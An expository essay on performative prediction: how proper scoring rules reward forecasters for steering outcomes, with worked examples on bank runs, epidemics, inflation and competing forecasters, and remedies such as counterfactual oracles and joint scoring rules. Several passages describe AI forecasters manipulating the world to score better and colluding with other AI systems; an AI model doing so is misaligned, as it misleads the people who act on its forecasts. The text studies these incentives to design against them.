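A *scoring rule* turns a probabilistic forecast and the actual outcome into a number, such as a payment. The most obvious rule pays the forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened, but it encourages exaggeration even when the forecast can't affect the outcome, as with the weather. If she thinks there is a 70 percent chance of rain, then on average announcing 70 percent earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while announcing 100 percent earns 0.7.

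The *quadratic* rule avoids this. If p is the forecast probability of an event, the score is 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't. Scores run from 1, for a certain forecast that was right, to −1, for a certain forecast that was wrong. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

A weather forecaster can't change q, so her announcement affects only the term 2(p − q)², which is zero when p = q. So she does best by announcing the chance she believes in. A rule is called *proper* if honesty is always a best choice when the forecast can't affect the outcome, and *strictly proper* if honesty is the only best choice.

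The quadratic rule is a rescaled version of the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. Under another strictly proper rule, the *logarithmic* rule, the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Developers use the same formula, with the sign reversed, to train large language models to predict text.

### Making the outcome easier to predict

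The last term of the expected score, 2q(1 − q), is twice the variance of the event, so it penalizes unpredictability. A forecaster whose announcement affects q can reduce this penalty by moving q away from 50 percent, just as the forecaster at the village fair could reduce her squared error by making attendance steadier.

Suppose people react to the forecast of an event in such a way that its chance is

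f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.6).

The only self-fulfilling forecast is 60 percent. The table shows what happens when the forecaster exaggerates.

| Forecast | Chance that follows | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.4800 | 0.5200 |
| 65% | 61.25% | 0.0028 | 0.4747 | 0.5225 |
| 70% | 62.5% | 0.0113 | 0.4688 | 0.5200 |

The forecaster does best by announcing 65 percent, although she knows that the chance will then be only 61.25 percent. Exaggerating slightly improves her score because even a small exaggeration makes the event more predictable, while adding almost nothing to the penalty for inaccuracy, which grows with the square of the error.

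The more the forecast influences the event, the more the forecaster exaggerates. If the 0.25 in the formula were 0.4, her best forecast would be 80 percent, and the event would then have a 68 percent chance of happening. If it were 0.5, she would announce that the event was certain, and it would happen 80 percent of the time. When people react against the forecast, she understates the chance instead. With −0.25 in the formula, her best forecast is about 58.3 percent, because announcing a lower figure raises the chance to 60.4 percent, further from an even bet.

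Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a forecaster can sometimes score higher with a forecast that does not come true than with one that does. They start with an audience that makes every forecast come true. Any forecast is then honest, but a strictly proper rule gives some honest forecasts a higher score than others. Under the quadratic rule, for example, an honest forecast of 100 percent scores 1 on average and an honest forecast of 60 percent scores 0.52. Suppose instead that the audience's reaction pulls the chance slightly towards 60 percent, so that after a forecast of p the event has probability f(p) = 0.6 + 0.9(p − 0.6). Only the forecast of 60 percent now comes true. But after a forecast of 100 percent the event still happens 96 percent of the time, so that forecast scores 0.92 on average, more than the 0.52 for the honest one.

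Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-fulfilling, leaving aside forecasts that call some outcome impossible. Exceptions require a coincidence. For example, the reaction function might be flat at the self-fulfilling forecast, so that a small exaggeration doesn't affect the outcome, or the self-fulfilling forecast might be exactly 50 percent under the quadratic rule.

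### The oracle game

Whether the forecaster exaggerates depends on whether she considers her own influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues model this as a two-player game they call the *oracle game*. The first player chooses a forecast p, and the second chooses an estimate q of what will happen after that forecast. A proper scoring rule rewards the first player for matching q and the second for matching f(p). The second player could be a separate person or represent the forecaster's own beliefs about the world.

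If both players choose at the same time under a strictly proper rule, the first player's best response is p = q and the second player's is q = f(p). Both hold only if p = f(p), so the Nash equilibria are exactly the self-fulfilling forecasts. In the example above, both players choose 60 percent. If the first player raised her forecast to 65 percent while the second stayed at 60, she would lose 0.005.

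The result changes if the first player moves first and the second player sees her choice. When she announces 65 percent, the second player's estimate moves to 61.25 percent, and the first player gains. A first mover who foresees this picks the forecast with the highest expected score once its effect is included. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call this forecast *performatively optimal*. They call a forecast *performatively stable* if it is best given the outcome it produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is self-fulfilling.

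The difference is much larger for the newspaper that forecasts a bank run. Given how its readers react, three forecasts are self-fulfilling (10, 60 and 90 percent), but a different forecast scores best.

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run that follows | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

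An editor who cares only about her score will print that a run is certain, even though she has nothing against the bank and gains nothing from its failure. She chooses this forecast because it will lead readers to withdraw their money, and a bank that almost certainly fails is easy to forecast. She could have printed 10 percent, been exactly right, and left the bank with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a run.

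Even if the editor had to choose among the three self-fulfilling forecasts, she wouldn't be neutral. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a strictly proper rule never gives the highest expected score to a self-fulfilling forecast that lies between two others. She would reject 60 percent and be indifferent between 10 and 90 percent, but under a less symmetrical rule she would prefer one of those two.

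### How large the error can be

A single formula shows what determines the error when an event either happens or doesn't. Let H(q) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the chance of the event is q. For the quadratic rule, H(q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q). If the best-scoring forecast p is somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and the functions are smooth, then

p − f(p) = f′(p) × H′(p) / H″(p).

The slope f′ is the forecaster's influence on the outcome. H′ is the rate at which the honest score changes with the chance, which gives her an incentive to change that chance. H″, the curvature of H, measures how steep the penalty is for a small misreport. For the quadratic rule, H′/H″ equals p − 0.5, so the error is the slope times the distance between the forecast and 50 percent. In the example, the error is 0.25 × 0.15, or 3.75 points.

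Since no forecast is more than 50 points from 50 percent, the error under the quadratic rule is never more than half the largest slope of f. A slope of 0.25 limits it to 12.5 points. Oesterheld and colleagues calculate a tighter limit for the logarithmic rule, about 0.22 times the slope, or 5.6 points here. They also prove similar limits for any number of outcomes. If the slope stays below 1, they can also limit the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the self-fulfilling one.

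In the worst cases computed for two outcomes and straight-line reactions, forecasters under both rules reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes the worst errors shrank, because an extreme forecast then nearly fulfills itself. With a slope of 0.8 in our example, the forecaster announces certainty and is off by only 8 points.

One simulation tested a forecaster against random audiences, with five possible outcomes. For each outcome, it randomly drew the probabilities that would follow if the forecaster called that outcome certain. A forecast that spread probability across several outcomes led to the corresponding weighted average of those probabilities. The simulation started with 1,000 audiences and dropped 52 because the calculation took more than two minutes, which left 948. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that followed it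 was 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the self-fulfilling forecast was 0.152.

A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. They correlated somewhat more with how lopsided the self-fulfilling forecast was (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31). So a forecaster with modest influence can still have a reason to mislead if one outcome is already likely. These audiences are invented, however, and nobody has shown that real ones resemble them. The simulated forecaster also knows exactly how people will react, which makes her influence easier to exploit than it would be in practice.

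### Rules that punish misreporting more

The formula shows that a larger H″ relative to H′ makes the error smaller. For the exponential function H(q) = e^(Kq), H′/H″ is 1/K everywhere, so the error is the slope divided by K. The designer can make it as small as she likes by increasing K. In the example with a slope of 0.25, a K of 10 reduces the error from 3.75 points to 2.5, and a K of 100 reduces it to 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules to prove that, for two outcomes and any limit on the slope of f, some scoring rule keeps the error below any chosen size.

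This rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. The loss from a misreport of a given size is proportional to e^(Kq). With a K of 100, a forecaster who would lose one dollar by misreporting when the true chance is 50 percent would lose about 17 million dollars for the same mistake when the true chance is two thirds. No employer could offer such a contract. Software trained on this rule might forecast well near two thirds but badly near one half, where mistakes hardly affect its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a small enough guaranteed error has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the guarantee gets tighter.

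The exponential rule also strengthens the forecaster's preference among self-fulfilling forecasts. It rewards high forecasts far more than low ones, so with a K of 100 the bank's forecaster would announce a little over 91 percent and be nearly right. A mirror-image rule would lead her to announce about 10 percent. Either rule would remove most of the inaccuracy, but by choosing between them the designer would also decide whether the bank was likely to fail.

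With three outcomes, even impractical rules can't make the error arbitrarily small. H can then be pictured as a height above the triangle of possible forecasts, with contour lines joining forecasts whose honest scores are equal. The proof uses a gently curving stretch of contour and an audience that responds to a misreport along it by moving the true probabilities uphill. The forecaster loses little from the misreport, because the contour is nearly straight, and she gains from the move uphill. The designer can make H steeper, but that increases the loss and the gain together.

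This theorem rules out a perfect remedy but not useful ones. When influence is weak, the proof shows that an error of only about 1.3 percent of the slope is unavoidable, while the quadratic rule's limit for three outcomes is about 82 percent of the slope. The best achievable guarantee could be anywhere between the two. The theorem is also about the worst audience, so a designer who knew more about how people react might do better with a rule made for them.

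### Forecasting for a policymaker with a target

The same incentive affects someone who gives a point forecast to a decision maker. In Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, the forecaster's penalty is her squared error, and she knows where the outcome is heading if nobody intervenes. The decision maker doesn't know this, but reacts to the forecast to bring the outcome closer to a target.

Suppose inflation is heading for 4 percent and the central bank's target is 2 percent. As in the earlier inflation example, the bank lowers inflation by x points for every point by which the forecast exceeds the target. If the forecaster knows that x is 1, she can announce 3 percent, and inflation will be exactly 3 percent. Now suppose she knows only that the bank is equally likely to ignore the forecast (x = 0) or react strongly to it (x = 2).

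| Forecast | Inflation if x = 0 | Inflation if x = 2 | Average inflation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% | 1.0 |
| 2.8% | 4% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.8 |

A forecast of 3 percent is right on average, but 2.8 has the smallest expected squared error. The further the forecast is from the target, the more the bank's unpredictable reaction can move inflation, so the forecaster announces a figure closer to the target. If inflation were heading for zero instead, she would announce 1.2 percent and average inflation would be 0.8. If she knew x, her forecast would not be biased.

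The bank in this example takes the forecast at face value, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that the bias remains even if the bank understands what the forecaster is doing. Suppose the bank works out where inflation is heading and closes either 10 or 90 percent of the gap to its target, with equal probability. When inflation is heading for 4 percent, average inflation is then 3 percent, but in equilibrium the forecaster announces 2.6. This doesn't mislead the bank, which knows how she forecasts and correctly infers from 2.6 that inflation is heading for 4. If she announced 3, the bank would infer that inflation was heading for about 5.3 and might overreact, which would raise her average squared error from 0.8 to 2.2.

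Economists usually treat a persistent bias in real forecasts as a sign that the forecaster is irrational or minds errors in one direction more than in the other. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu look at the inflation forecasts that US Federal Reserve staff prepare for policymakers, which were too high for some long periods and too low for others. For much of the 1980s and 1990s, inflation tended to be about one percentage point higher when the forecast was one point higher. By the mid-2000s, inflation tended to be lower when the forecast was higher, and later the relationship almost disappeared.

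Their model can produce both patterns without irrationality or lopsided preferences, which is a good reason not to infer either from bias alone. But this is weak evidence that feedback caused the patterns. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't estimate how strongly or how unpredictably policymakers reacted in each period, and they say other factors may have contributed. The staff also start from an assumed path for interest rates, so it is unclear how much they allow for policymakers' response to the forecast.

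### Leaving influence out of the reward

If the trouble comes from rewarding the forecaster for her own influence, a designer might try to remove that reward. Ideally, the payment would depend only on the gap between p and f(p), so every self-fulfilling forecast would earn the maximum. But f(p), like the mean outcome in Geiger and colleagues' measure, can't be observed on any single day.

Designers of forecasting software have another option, because they choose how it learns from its scores. Suppose a program announces 60 percent in our first example, and after each outcome its designers adjust the forecast in whichever direction would have scored better for that outcome, ignoring that a different forecast might have changed it. At 60 percent these adjustments cancel out on average, because the event happens 60 percent of the time. A program that tries different forecasts and keeps the one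 with the highest average score will instead end up at 65 percent, because those scores reflect each forecast's effect on the outcome.

Both methods reward accuracy, and an outsider might not notice the difference. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that designers can also accidentally bring back the steering of outcomes if they compare many learning methods and keep the one whose forecasts earn the highest total score. A program may also learn to pursue something other than what its training rewarded, and this may show only when the program is given new questions.

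Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* presents the worry about AI forecasters informally. It describes a machine that can predict everything from the weather to politics, and asks whether a machine built only to predict would come to manipulate the world. John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) considers a machine whose model of the world may include a device called the Predict-O-Matic, without the machine identifying that device with itself. Such a machine could model how the device's forecasts affect people and still not treat its own answer as a way to affect them. In the oracle game, this corresponds to choosing p while taking q as given, and the result is a self-fulfilling forecast. The kind of machine that training produces depends on the training method, not on the scoring rule alone.

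### Warnings and unread forecasts

People don't always want a self-fulfilling forecast. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its people repent, and the city survives. His forecast was wrong but more useful than an accurate one would have been.

Suppose a city has an 80 percent chance of an epidemic if nobody takes precautions, and that people take more precautions the higher the forecast, so that f(p) = 0.8(1 − p). The quadratic rule then gives these scores:

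| Forecast of an epidemic | Chance that follows | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 43% | 0.51 |
| 80% | 16% | −0.09 |
| 100% | 0% | −1.00 |

A forecaster who wants a high score announces a chance of about 46 percent and leaves the city with a 43 percent chance of an epidemic. The warning that prevents the epidemic altogether earns the worst score possible. An audience that judges forecasters by whether their predictions come true will also penalize that warning, even without a scoring formula, and may stop listening to the person who protected it. She could protect her reputation by saying what will happen both with and without precautions. But the city can then check only the prediction that matches what people actually did, unless a similar city nearby ignored the danger and can serve as a comparison.

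Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring a forecast only when nobody reads it. Their forecaster is an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. A random device occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle is rewarded for accuracy only in those cases. It therefore does best by always giving the answer that would be accurate if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram, showing that the oracle has no incentive to influence what happens after people read its answer because this has no effect on its reward.

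For the epidemic, this oracle announces 80 percent. People read the warning and take precautions, which lowers the chance to 16 percent, and the oracle loses no reward for the mismatch. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) likewise argues that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want predictions that help stop the predicted events from happening.

When the device erases the answer, the city gets no warning and faces the full 80 percent risk. The designers must also be able to score the erased answers. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, Armstrong and O'Rorke note that someone has to test the treatment without anyone having read the oracle's answer. Finally, the scheme requires that people not respond to an erased answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the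 second oracle's answer, so an oracle's answer would again influence the outcome.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses to plan its answer, so people still receive every real warning. But if people read every real answer, it is harder to check whether the oracle correctly models what would happen if they didn't.

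An accurate forecast of what would happen without a forecast can also be wrong about what happens with one. If the bank would have a 30 percent chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing, the oracle announces 30 percent, which stops being right once readers see it. If Ann and Ben toss coins to choose their gym slots when they have no forecast, the oracle announces that each is equally likely to take either slot, which doesn't help them avoid each other. They need a forecast that influences their choices, and this scoring method leaves that influence out.

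## What happens when several forecasters compete?

The forecasters in the previous section had no rivals. In practice, dozens of people forecast inflation, elections and company profits, and newspapers and clients compare them. We start with the simpler case in which forecasts don't affect the outcome, because competition changes what forecasters announce even then.

### Contests with one winner

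Some contests reward only the forecaster who comes closest. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, has typically published an article about the most accurate economist in its half-yearly survey. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) model a contest like this with a very large number of forecasters. Each forecaster knows a shared public estimate of the outcome and has a private estimate, and they all announce their forecasts at the same time.

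Suppose the public estimate of next year's growth is 2 percent, a forecaster's private estimate is 4 percent, and the two are equally precise. She expects growth of 3 percent, and would announce that if her pay depended only on her own accuracy. In the contest, she also cares how many people would share the prize with her. If the others are honest, their forecasts lean towards 2 percent, so fewer of them will be right if growth is far from 2. Moving slightly above 3 hardly lowers her chance of being right, because her bell curve is nearly flat around its peak at 3, but it means she would share the prize with fewer people. Her best forecast is 4 percent, the same as her private estimate.

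If everyone ignored the public estimate, however, the crowding would be the same everywhere and she would do best to announce 3 after all. The equilibrium lies in between. If a is the precision of the public estimate and b the precision of each private one, an honest forecaster gives her private estimate a weight of b/(a + b), while in equilibrium a contestant gives it

(√(b² + 4ab) − b) / 2a.

With equal precisions, this weight is about 0.62 instead of 0.5, so she announces 3.24 percent. Morris and Shin's investors made the opposite adjustment because they wanted to be close to each other. A reader who knows how the contest works can undo the exaggeration and recover her private estimate of 4 percent.

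The exaggeration is far greater when nobody has private information. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests in which everyone knows the same true probabilities and the closest forecast wins, with ties broken at random. Suppose ten forecasters all know that the chance of rain is 30 percent. If they all announce 30, each wins one time in ten. But a forecaster who announces 29 instead wins alone whenever it stays dry, which is 70 percent of the time.

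In equilibrium, three forecasters announce that rain is certain and seven that it is impossible. Each of the three wins with probability 0.3/3 and each of the seven with probability 0.7/7, so everyone has a 10 percent chance. A forecaster who switched from "impossible" to "certain" would lower her chance to 0.3/4, or 7.5 percent, and one who switched the other way would lower hers to 0.7/8, or 8.75 percent. A forecaster who announced the true 30 percent would never win, because one of the extreme forecasts is always exactly right.

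The average of the ten forecasts is still 30 percent. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if p₀ is the probability of the least likely outcome, every pure equilibrium consists of extreme forecasts once there are more than 1/p₀ forecasters, and a pure equilibrium always exists once there are at least 2/p₀. In this example, those thresholds are four and seven forecasters. They also show that as more forecasters enter, the share who announce each outcome approaches its true probability. A reader can therefore learn the chance of rain from all the forecasts together, but almost nothing from just one.

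### Reputation

Many forecasters never enter a contest and instead want clients to think they are well informed. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's second model, the market judges a forecaster's talent by comparing her forecast with what happened. Talented forecasters have private estimates closer to the truth. The forecaster with a private estimate of 4 percent expects growth of 3 percent, so she wants the market to believe that her private estimate was 3. If the market takes forecasts at face value, she announces 2.5 percent, as an honest forecaster with a private estimate of 3 would. Her forecast is then too close to the public estimate.

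A market that understands this won't take her forecast at face value, and she doesn't reveal everything she knows in any equilibrium. In one equilibrium she gives an unbiased but vague forecast, saying only whether her private estimate is above or below the public one. If both estimates have a standard deviation of one point, a reader who hears "above" will expect growth of about 2.56 percent, whether her private estimate was 2.1 or 4. The results also assume that she doesn't know how talented she is. If she knows she is good, she has a reason to exaggerate, because better-informed people hold more unusual views.

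Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes do, because a forecaster with imperfect information stays close to the public estimate. Low variation therefore doesn't prove herding, although commentators often cite it as evidence. A better test is whether forecasts far from the public estimate tend to be too far from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies find this pattern, which fits their contest model. Roy Batchelor and Pami Dua found in 1992 that forecasters gave too little weight to forecasts others had released earlier, and Eric Zitzewitz found strong exaggeration among stock analysts. Luca Gemmi and Rosen Valchev likewise find that professional forecasters underweight the previous consensus. But Michael Keane and David Runkle found no reliable evidence of bias once they accounted for forecasters' tendency to be wrong together. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't prove that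 forecasters are competing for attention, because forecasters who overrate their own information would produce it too.

### Sharing the influence

When people act on forecasts, a lone forecaster paid for accuracy exaggerates more the further she can move the outcome. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of this influence. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change it can cause in people's behaviour by changing its predictions. The paper has in view firms such as video platforms, whose predictions about viewers determine what those viewers see.

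Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can't gain much by steering people instead of fitting its predictions to the data it already has. In a Nash equilibrium among several firms, each firm's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss on the resulting data by at most a constant times the firm's performative power. The constant reflects how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data.

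We can see the effect in the earlier example of an event with probability f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.6). Suppose that N forecasters have equal numbers of readers, so that p is now the average of their forecasts, and that the quadratic rule determines each one's pay. The error of a lone forecaster was the slope of f times the distance from her forecast to 50 percent. With N forecasters, each faces a slope of only 0.25/N, so in equilibrium

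p − f(p) = (0.25/N)(p − 0.5).

| Number of forecasters | Each one's forecast | Chance that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 61.25% |
| 2 | 62% | 60.5% |
| 10 | 60.34% | 60.09% |
| 100 | 60.03% | 60.01% |

A forecaster who exaggerates bears the full penalty for her own inaccuracy, but with ten forecasters she moves the outcome only a tenth as far as a sole forecaster would, and her rivals benefit from the greater predictability as much as she does. So as the number of forecasters grows, their forecasts approach the self-fulfilling 60 percent. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version for firms that share the public equally. As the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable prediction.

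Collusion reverses this. If the ten forecasters agree to act as one, they will all announce 65 percent, and each will score 0.5225 on average instead of 0.5203. The agreement is fragile, because a member who secretly announces 61.4 percent while the others stay at 65 will score 0.5249. But forecasters with the same owner don't need to trust each other, and Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership as one way firms could regain a monopolist's influence.

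The number of firms can also be a poor measure of their power. In another of Hardt and colleagues' models, two firms decide which applicants to accept, and applicants spend effort on meeting the standard. Applicants go to whichever firm has the lower standard, and this competition reduces each firm's power to zero even though there are only two. Hardt and colleagues suggest measuring a platform's power in practice by how much more often people choose an item when the platform moves it to the top of the page. This gives a lower limit on the platform's power and doesn't require deciding who its competitors are.

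### Prediction markets

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as a public forecast of the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues study a simplified version in which each trader submits one forecast and is paid according to a proper scoring rule. The market's forecast is the average of these forecasts, weighted by each trader's capital. They prove that in equilibrium, the traders' forecasts, the market's forecast and the event's resulting probability become arbitrarily close as the largest trader's share of the capital shrinks toward zero. Our table also describes this market if the traders have equal capital.

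One large trader can make the market's forecast inaccurate. Suppose she has half the capital in our example and many tiny traders have the rest. She will announce 61.7 percent and the market's forecast will be 61.0 percent, while the true chance and the small traders' forecasts will be 60.2 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, oddly, individual small traders are then more accurate than the market. If readers followed the small traders instead, those traders' forecasts would influence the outcome and the calculation would no longer hold.

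The theorem assumes that all the traders know how the public reacts and that each makes only one forecast. It doesn't show that an equilibrium exists, and markets are harder to analyse when traders have private information. It also doesn't determine which self-fulfilling forecast the market will be near. In the bank run example, a market with many small traders could be close to 10, 60 or 90 percent and be accurate in each case.

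### Paying forecasters relative to each other

Competition among many forecasters leaves only a small reward for steering. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows how to remove that reward with as few as two forecasters. Each forecaster's pay is her own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. If one forecaster makes the event more predictable, everyone's score rises equally and nobody's pay changes. In our example, two forecasters paid this way will both announce 60 percent, instead of the 62 percent they announced when paid only for their own scores.

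A contest with one winner rewards forecasters by rank, whereas under Hudson's rule the reward depends on the difference between their scores. A weather forecaster can't affect her rivals' scores, so under Hudson's rule she does best by maximising her own. If the scoring rule is proper, she does that by being honest.

Relative pay doesn't determine which self-fulfilling forecast the forecasters announce. If three of them forecast the bank run and the public reacts to their average, all three announcing 10 percent is an equilibrium, and so is all three announcing 60 percent or 90 percent. Relative pay can do more when one person decides what happens next, which is the case Hudson's main result covers.

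Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of dying is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate, because any forecast above 70 percent leads to a risk of 20 percent and any other forecast leads to a risk of 90 percent. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, which means the patient gets no extra care.

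The hospital could instead ask for two *conditional* forecasts, the risk with extra care and the risk without it, and choose the option with the lower risk. A lone forecaster can still gain by lying. If she tells the truth, the patient gets extra care and her expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.68. If she claims that the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 95 percent with it, the hospital withholds the care, her forecast of 90 percent is exactly right, and her expected score is 0.82. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can always prevent this if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. A rule could treat outcomes differently by rewarding the forecaster when patients survive, but then its designer would have to put a value on every possible outcome.

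Hudson's theorem shows that two or more forecasters can overcome this problem. It assumes that

- all the forecasters know the true probabilities,
- each one's pay is her score under a strictly proper rule minus the others' average score, and
- the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option and takes the option that then looks best.

In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option she would have chosen if she had known the truth, and all the forecasters are honest about that option.

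The hospital example shows why. Suppose both forecasters tell the lie about 95 percent. Their scores are equal, so each gets zero. If one switches to the truth, the hospital believes her more favourable forecast and gives the extra care. She beats her rival by 2(0.95 − 0.2)², or 1.125, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. If instead one forecaster makes a bad option look good and the hospital takes it, the other can tell the truth about that option without changing the decision, and she wins. If both are honest, each gets zero and neither can do better.

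Forecasts for options the decision maker rejects may still be wrong, because nobody can score them. Hudson also considers a decision maker who always picks an option on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. This rule makes the forecasters honest about every option, but if they make even slight errors, the choice becomes practically random.

The decision maker also has to describe the options in enough detail. A diner who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves the forecaster free to influence which dish she orders. More detail means more options, but Hudson shows that the decision maker can repeatedly divide them in half and ask which half to keep, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

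Hudson proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this result, and concludes that AI forecasters are unlikely to be honest in this way unless their designers choose such a rule. In a simulation, Hudson trained neural networks to forecast eight possible outcomes of eight possible actions. The training accounted for how each forecast affected the choice of action. Networks trained on their own scores became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Networks trained on relative scores became more accurate on both measures, and the decision maker did better. Relative scoring also reduced steering in networks that had already learned to steer. The simulated problems were small and artificial, and Hudson lists tests on real data as future work.

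### Collusion and unequal knowledge

Forecasters paid relative to each other can't increase their total pay by colluding, because the total is always zero. This makes relative pay safer than ordinary scores, which rewarded the ten colluding forecasters. But the forecasters also lose nothing if they all tell the same lie. If someone bribes them all to keep patients from getting extra care, or if they are AI systems that share an aim of their own, their pay gives them no reason as a group to refuse. Each could gain by betraying the others, so relative pay keeps them honest only if they can't or won't act together. One honest and well-informed forecaster outside the group makes a large difference, because the colluders can then change the decision only by exaggerating the merits of a worse option, and the honest forecaster will earn money at their expense.

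Cooperation among forecasters sometimes helps. Suppose twenty of them advise a hospital that uses the average forecast for each option, and all wrongly say the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 100 percent with it. One forecaster can't correct this alone. Even if she announces 100 percent without care and zero with it, the averages will be 90.5 and 95, and the hospital will still withhold the care. The shared error is therefore an equilibrium. But if nineteen of them told the truth together, they could change the decision and profit at the expense of the last. The earlier version of the paper, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), proves that the average works for any number of forecasters if we count only equilibria that no group can profitably leave. With two forecasters, it works without this condition. A hospital that picks one forecaster at random and follows her advice also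 avoids the problem.

Unequal knowledge is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a hospital must choose between a standard treatment and a new drug. Both forecasters know that the standard treatment has a 30 percent risk of death. The first also knows that the drug's risk is 40 percent, while the second thinks it is 60 percent. If both are honest, the hospital chooses the standard treatment and each gets zero. But if the first claims that the drug's risk is 29 percent, the hospital chooses the drug. Her forecast is off by 11 percentage points and her rival's by 20, so she gains 2(0.2² − 0.11²), or about 0.056. She gains by steering the hospital to the worse treatment because her rival knows less about the drug than she does.

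A shrewd rival might expect this and change his forecast, so we can't tell from the example what would happen in equilibrium. But it does show that honesty by both forecasters is no longer an equilibrium. Hudson leaves the case of unequal information open and points to simulations in which two forecasts differed because the program had randomly switched off parts of the network. Relative scoring still worked in those simulations, but both forecasts came from the same network, so neither had a lasting advantage on particular actions like the one the first forecaster has with the drug.

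The same problem arises when forecasters can make the world less predictable, because a forecaster who knows more than her rivals about some unpredictable option can gain when the decision maker chooses it. In the online discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a reader asked whether competing forecasters might try to do this. The reply was that it would hurt them all equally and so cancel out, which is true if they all know the same things.

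## Can a forecaster learn which forecasts come true?

Hudson's competing forecasters knew all the true probabilities, and most of the forecasters in earlier examples knew exactly how people would react. A real forecaster usually knows neither. She has a record of her published forecasts and what happened after each one, and she can add to it only by publishing another forecast for people to act on.

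### Overshooting

The simplest method is to forecast whatever happened last time. In the gym example, the forecasts can then alternate between (0,0) and (1,1) forever, because Ann and Ben respond to each forecast by both choosing the other slot.

Geiger and colleagues' remedy is to correct the forecast for only some of the people at a time. After forecasting (0,0) and seeing (1,1), the forecaster corrects only Ann's part and announces (1,0). Ann now expects Ben in slot 0 and takes slot 1, while Ben expects Ann in slot 1 and takes slot 0, so the forecast comes true. When chance plays a part, the forecaster repeats each forecast many times to see its results. If her corrections lead back to a forecast she has already used, she tries an unused one at random. If the game has a strict equilibrium and she repeats each forecast often enough, she will almost certainly end up announcing an equilibrium.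 The method suits only small groups, because even ten people and two slots give 1,024 possible forecasts.

For large groups, Geiger and colleagues use a damped rule:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (outcome − old forecast).

If α is 1, the forecaster repeats the last outcome. If α is smaller, she moves her forecast only part of the way towards it. Statisticians have long used this formula, called exponential smoothing, to forecast things that don't react to the forecast.

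Suppose that when the forecast is P, the evening share at a large gym is f(P) = 1.25 − 1.5P, limited to between 0 and 100 percent. The self-fulfilling forecast is 50 percent, but the forecaster doesn't know this and starts at 60 percent.

| α | Successive forecasts (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 35, 72.5, 16.3, 100, 0, 100, 0 … |
| 0.8 | 60, 40, 60, 40 … |
| 0.6 | 60, 45, 52.5, 48.8 … |
| 0.4 | 60, 50, 50, 50 … |
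| 0.1 | 60, 57.5, 55.6, 54.2 … |

Each correction multiplies the forecast's distance from 50 percent by 1 − α(1 − b), where b is the slope of f. The forecasts therefore converge if α(1 − b) is between 0 and 2, and they reach 50 percent in one step if α = 1/(1 − b). Here b is −1.5, so they converge for any positive α below 0.8, and fastest when α is 0.4.

If b is above 1, as it is at the newspaper's unstable forecast of 60 percent, no positive α works. Smaller steps prevent overshooting, but they can't stop a forecast from moving further and further away in one direction.

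The best α depends on the slope, which the forecaster has to estimate. Attendance records from before she published anything can't help, because nobody was reacting to a forecast then. If nothing else varied, two published forecasts would be enough to find the slope. In the example, forecasts of 60 and 57.5 percent lead to shares of 35 and 38.75 percent, which gives a slope of −1.5.

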